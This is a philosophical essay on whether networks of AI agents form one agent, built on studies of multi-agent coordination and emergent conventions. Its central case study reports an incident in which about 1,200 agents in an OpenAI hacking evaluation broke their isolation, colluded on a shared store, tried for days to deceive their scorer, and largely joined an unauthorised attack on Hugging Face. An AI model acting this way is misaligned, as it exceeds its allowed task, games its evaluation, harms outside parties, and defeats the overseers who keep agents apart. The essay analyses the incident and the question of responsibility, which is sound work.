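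Scheler thought of a person as one centre of acts. He wrote nothing about machines, so applying this idea to them is an inference. He probably wouldn't have taken a model's many voices as evidence of more than one person, since in his theory one person performs acts of very different kinds. A model can also apologise in its tenth reply for a mistake in its third, which at least looks like two acts from one centre. But for Scheler this centre is a unity of experiencing, and referring back to a mistake does not show that anyone experienced making it.

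Scheler held that two different persons cannot bear the same value. If we extend this principle to AI systems, a thousand assistants with exactly the same values would have to be one person, even if they held contradictory beliefs about the bridge. Scheler would more likely have denied that they were persons at all. He thought that every person is an individual simply by being a person, and this is hard to believe of a character that a company can copy for each new customer.

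## Whether many AI agents can be one agent

Several AI systems can be separate agents and still work together, as people do in a company. Such a team can do better than one model alone without being more than the sum of its parts, although engineers often cite the better performance as evidence that it is more. Ten people searching a field, for example, will find a lost ring sooner than one person will, even if they ignore each other. To find out whether a team is more than a collection, someone has to measure how its members' behaviour fits together.

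### A guessing game for ten

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies coordination in a game for ten agents, all running the model GPT-4.1. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

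Agents who all reason in the same way usually can't win. Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 127. If they all say 12, the total is 120, and if they all then say 13, it is 130. They can alternate between the two forever. To win, some have to say 12 while others say 13, although nobody can tell them which to choose. People who play the game do this by settling into different roles.

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several things give together but not separately. Take a light on a staircase with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, which is on whenever the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, someone who sees one switch learns nothing about the light, but someone who sees both knows whether it is on. Write X₁ and X₂ for the two positions and T for the state of the light. The information that the switches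 give about the light then has four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S.

U₁ is the information available only from the first switch, U₂ is the information available only from the second, R is the redundant information available from either one, and S is the synergy. Here S is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and the other three terms are zero. By contrast, if two thermometers always show the same reading, all their information about the temperature is redundant.

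One of Riedl's tests measures how well two agents' current guesses predict what both will guess next, and how much of that prediction requires knowing both current guesses. He ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to keep halving the range. The second added a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added both a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement it. In the table, a result is significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty.

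| Instructions | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Did three agents together help predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 37% | No |
| Rules and persona | 44% | No |
| Rules, persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes |

Riedl has good evidence that instructions change how agents coordinate. Telling agents to think about each other made the group as a whole more predictable and made its members differ more consistently from one another. It is much less clear whether this increased synergy, because how much he finds depends heavily on how he measures it. The groups given this instruction did worst on the test of pairs, and knowing a third agent's guess added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the best pair. In a more detailed version of the test, when Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents who each search alone, only those told to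 think about others showed synergy. When he instead removed simple trends over time, they were the only groups that did not show it.

The three sets of groups won about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl takes this to mean that a good team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. Stronger models played much better. Groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60 to 75 per cent of their games, compared with 5.5 to 14 per cent for groups running a small Llama model. Agents running Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others would do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept changing their answer.

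*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of measurement for anyone who credits AI systems with emergence, and uses Riedl's study as an example. This would improve on comparing scores. But the switches on the staircase have as much synergy as two switches can have, and they have no beliefs or goals. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, which occurs in very simple systems. A committee whose members all know the same things might show mostly redundancy and still keep its promises. Synergy is evidence that a group is more than a sum, in the sense that its members' behaviour provides more information together than the total each provides separately, but it doesn't show whether the group is an agent.

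### Conventions that nobody chose

A population of AI agents can also come to behave uniformly without a common aim. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, took 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five games, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

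With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 reached agreement about as quickly. Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first game.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Agents running one Llama model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, consistent with chance. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. By the third game, they chose M 56 per cent of the time. This shift came mainly from agents that had failed to match twice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small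 differences like this grew as the agents played each other, so populations tended to settle on M.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises without individual bias. The agents' first choices are unbiased, but the collective bias depends on how each agent responds to a particular history. Someone who tested one agent with every possible history could work out what a population would tend to do. So the bias reduces to facts about individuals, just as the triangle that three people form in a field reduces to where each person stands. But a developer who tests each agent only at the start would miss the bias, which is a good reason to test groups as well.

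Some conventions were much more stable than others. Once a population had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 per cent (one agent in 48) and 67 per cent of the population to overturn the convention.

None of these agents intended the population to agree on a letter, or even knew there was a population, so they don't share an intention by Bratman's conditions. They are more like Hume's rowers, who coordinate their strokes without promising to, although each rower knows about the other.

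### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents did work on common projects. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and started tens of thousands of agents, each with a program to attack and one flaw it was allowed to use. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages in a store of software that they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

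Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them study the agents' messages and written reasoning for six days, and could remove confidential details from what they published. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They warn that it tended to adopt the agents' perspective and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Because this section is about coordination, the evidence calls for some caution.

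Each agent began with the goal of passing its own test. Those with impossible tasks all came to want a way to fool the automatic scorer that would work for every one of them. If that were all, they would be like Searle's first class of business graduates, who have matching goals but no pact. But some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose and urged them to take part. One wrote that the experiment would help hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". An agent that expected to be disqualified gave up little by agreeing, but it also had little to gain. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain their willingness.

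The agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or indirectly. The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's use of shared tools, but they sometimes conflicted anyway.

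If these agents have intentions at all, several of their projects roughly meet Bratman's conditions. The agents aimed at a common result and fitted their plans together on a board they could all read. The recruiter's appeal to a commitment also resembles the rebuke that Gilbert's theory entitles Andrea to give Heinrich for leaving their walk. This is weaker evidence, since a model trained on human writing may talk about commitments without having made any. But it seems reasonable to say that hundreds of agents carried out the attack together.

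To be a group agent, the board would also have needed its own judgements and goals, and a way to keep them consistent. It had the beginnings of this. When one agent claimed a useful discovery, another sometimes tested the claim, and many others then relied on it. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a successor with a larger budget so the work could continue.

There is less evidence that the board could correct itself. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Many could have passed by submitting answers they already had, but they spent days trying to deceive the scorer instead. This error doesn't prove that the board was not an agent, since an agent can be wrong for a long time. But even when somebody did change course, it is hard to attribute the change to the board. The main coordinator hoped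 that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the tests, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, but this was a change in one agent's plan.

The agents also seldom objected to what the others were doing. Of 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, counts about twenty that asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three that considered warning humans, though none is known to have done so. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and was then apparently persuaded to run an experiment that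 would make it fail. An agent could use VETO to protect a shared tool, which is very different from voting on whether to attack a company.

Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. This suggests that the board's organisation depended on particular members, but so many other agents had also stopped that the rest had little chance to reorganise before Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

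Mother Jones reports that David Rein, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, called the agents a "complex mini-society". That seems more accurate than calling them a single agent. A society can contain organised groups, and some of the board's projects may have been organised enough to count as group agents for a day or two.

We can only infer what Scheler would have thought of the board. The rush to join the attack looks a little like the contagion he describes in a mass, but these agents gave reasons for joining. To form a collective person, they would have to live through things together. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others, but it could have written this without experiencing anything.

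### Copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who thinks a model's weights are the agent might conclude that the board had only two members, each in many places at once.

The founder of the board and its successor are a good test of this idea, since they had the same task and probably the same weights. The successor chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder, introduced itself, and asked for the founder's notes because it didn't know what the founder had found out. On Rovane's account, they therefore had two points of view. Reading the notes brought these closer together, but each agent still decided for itself what to do next.

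Sharing weights does make it easier for agents to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to follow without more context, perhaps because the sender was a copy working on a similar task. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also expect the goals of copies to conflict less than those of other agents.

Copies of an AI agent can be alike without being one agent. If identical twins in different towns both take an umbrella when it rains, we don't conclude that they are one agent. A copy might reason that others in its position will decide as it does, so it can choose for all of them. This may help copies coordinate without communicating, but each copy still has to do the reasoning, and the method becomes unreliable once they know different things.

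Sameness can even make it harder for a group to be more than the sum of its members. In Riedl's game, agents that think alike overshoot together. List and Pettit's argument for group agents also depends on members disagreeing. If all three judges held the same view on every question, the court would never have to adopt a judgement that most of them rejected. Copies can disagree as much as the judges do if they have different evidence, but with the same evidence they are likely to make the same mistakes. The agents on the board based their false belief about the scorer on a published paper about the test, and a more varied group might have included an agent that doubted it.

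### General ability from narrow agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, focus mainly on groups of agents that differ from one another. Researchers usually imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, as one very capable model. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might first arise from a network of agents with narrower abilities. They call this patchwork AGI. One reason to expect it is that a company with a simple job will often prefer a cheap specialized agent to an expensive model that can do everything.

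Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent can write. The first agent divides up the task. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The fact that the report takes a group doesn't make the group an agent. The first agent is in charge throughout, so we can just as well say that it writes the report with help from the others. They think a network might also manage without anyone in charge, if agents could find and hire each other directly.

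Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of AI agents both to companies and to financial markets, and whether such a network is one agent depends largely on which comparison is right. A large city can perform a heart transplant, build a bridge and put on an opera, although no resident can do all three. In that sense the city has very general abilities, but it doesn't have a general plan. A network of AI agents might be like this, and Tomašev and colleagues partly accept the point when they describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" and not an entity.

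They suggest two ways to recognise patchwork AGI. One is to look for a wide range of tasks that the network can regularly do but no member can do alone, and the other is to look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Clusters seem the better evidence of a group agent, since a market can also do what none of its traders can. But a cluster might be just a busy supply chain, so we would also need to know whether it keeps to its plans when some members leave, and whether it revises plans that conflict with each other.

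The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the hypothesis only in part. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But the agents were mostly copies of one model rather than narrow specialists, and they specialized only by taking on different jobs.

A network of AI agents can be dangerous without being an agent itself. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, points out that making each agent follow its rules does not guarantee that the network will behave well. Ashery's populations are a harmless example, since nobody could have predicted from each agent's first move which letter a population would settle on.

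### Who answers for a network

The agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face were clearly OpenAI's. In a report quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote that without proper safeguards AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But an organisation can still be responsible for harm that nobody directed, as with the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. OpenAI chose the tests and was responsible for keeping the agents apart. Earlier that month it had paused some tests because agents had gained administrator access to the same software store. It replaced the store before restarting the tests, so it had not simply ignored the danger, but it is the obvious party to ask whether this was enough. It has since promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring and a faster response to security alerts.

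The board could not have answered for itself. Many of its members seem to have recognised that the attack was wrong, which comes close to one of Pettit's conditions for responsibility. But the board had no authorised spokesperson, and by the time anyone wanted an explanation, most of the agents had stopped running. OpenAI later shut down the model that most of them were copies of. If we blamed the board, nobody would be left to apologise, pay for the damage or do better next time, but OpenAI can do all three.

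Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents have several owners and people work alongside them. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might hire people for expert advice or physical work. They would still call the network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Suppose a network manages flats for several landlords. One agent lists a flat as empty because its records are out of date, another orders new locks for all empty flats, and a third hires a locksmith. The locksmith changes the locks while the tenant is on holiday, and the tenant can't get back in.

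The locksmith's work was part of what the network did, but he may have no interest in its goals, like the graduate student whose rocket research helped the United States in the space race. He should answer for what he knew and for any questions he should have asked, such as why there was post on the mat. It would be unfair to make him answer for the whole eviction just because he is the only human the tenant can find.

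Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. This would help greatly if one agent had clearly done wrong. In the tenant's case, it might only identify three companies, each of which had given its agent reasonable instructions. They also suggest treating a network more like a firm, which the law can hold liable as a single body. The tenant could then make a claim without proving which agent was at fault. But a firm usually has assets, an address and people who decided to set it up, while a network that formed by itself may have none of these. Two of their other proposals would probably help her more. Owners could have to buy insurance before their agents joined a network, and agents could have to put down a deposit that they would lose if they acted maliciously or negligently.

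They also want people to check AI agents' actions before those actions affect the outside world, but they admit that a network might produce far more requests than anyone could examine. A reviewer who approves ten thousand requests a day has little real control over any of them. If the law held her responsible for whatever she approved, someone would answer for the network, but she could seldom have prevented the harm.
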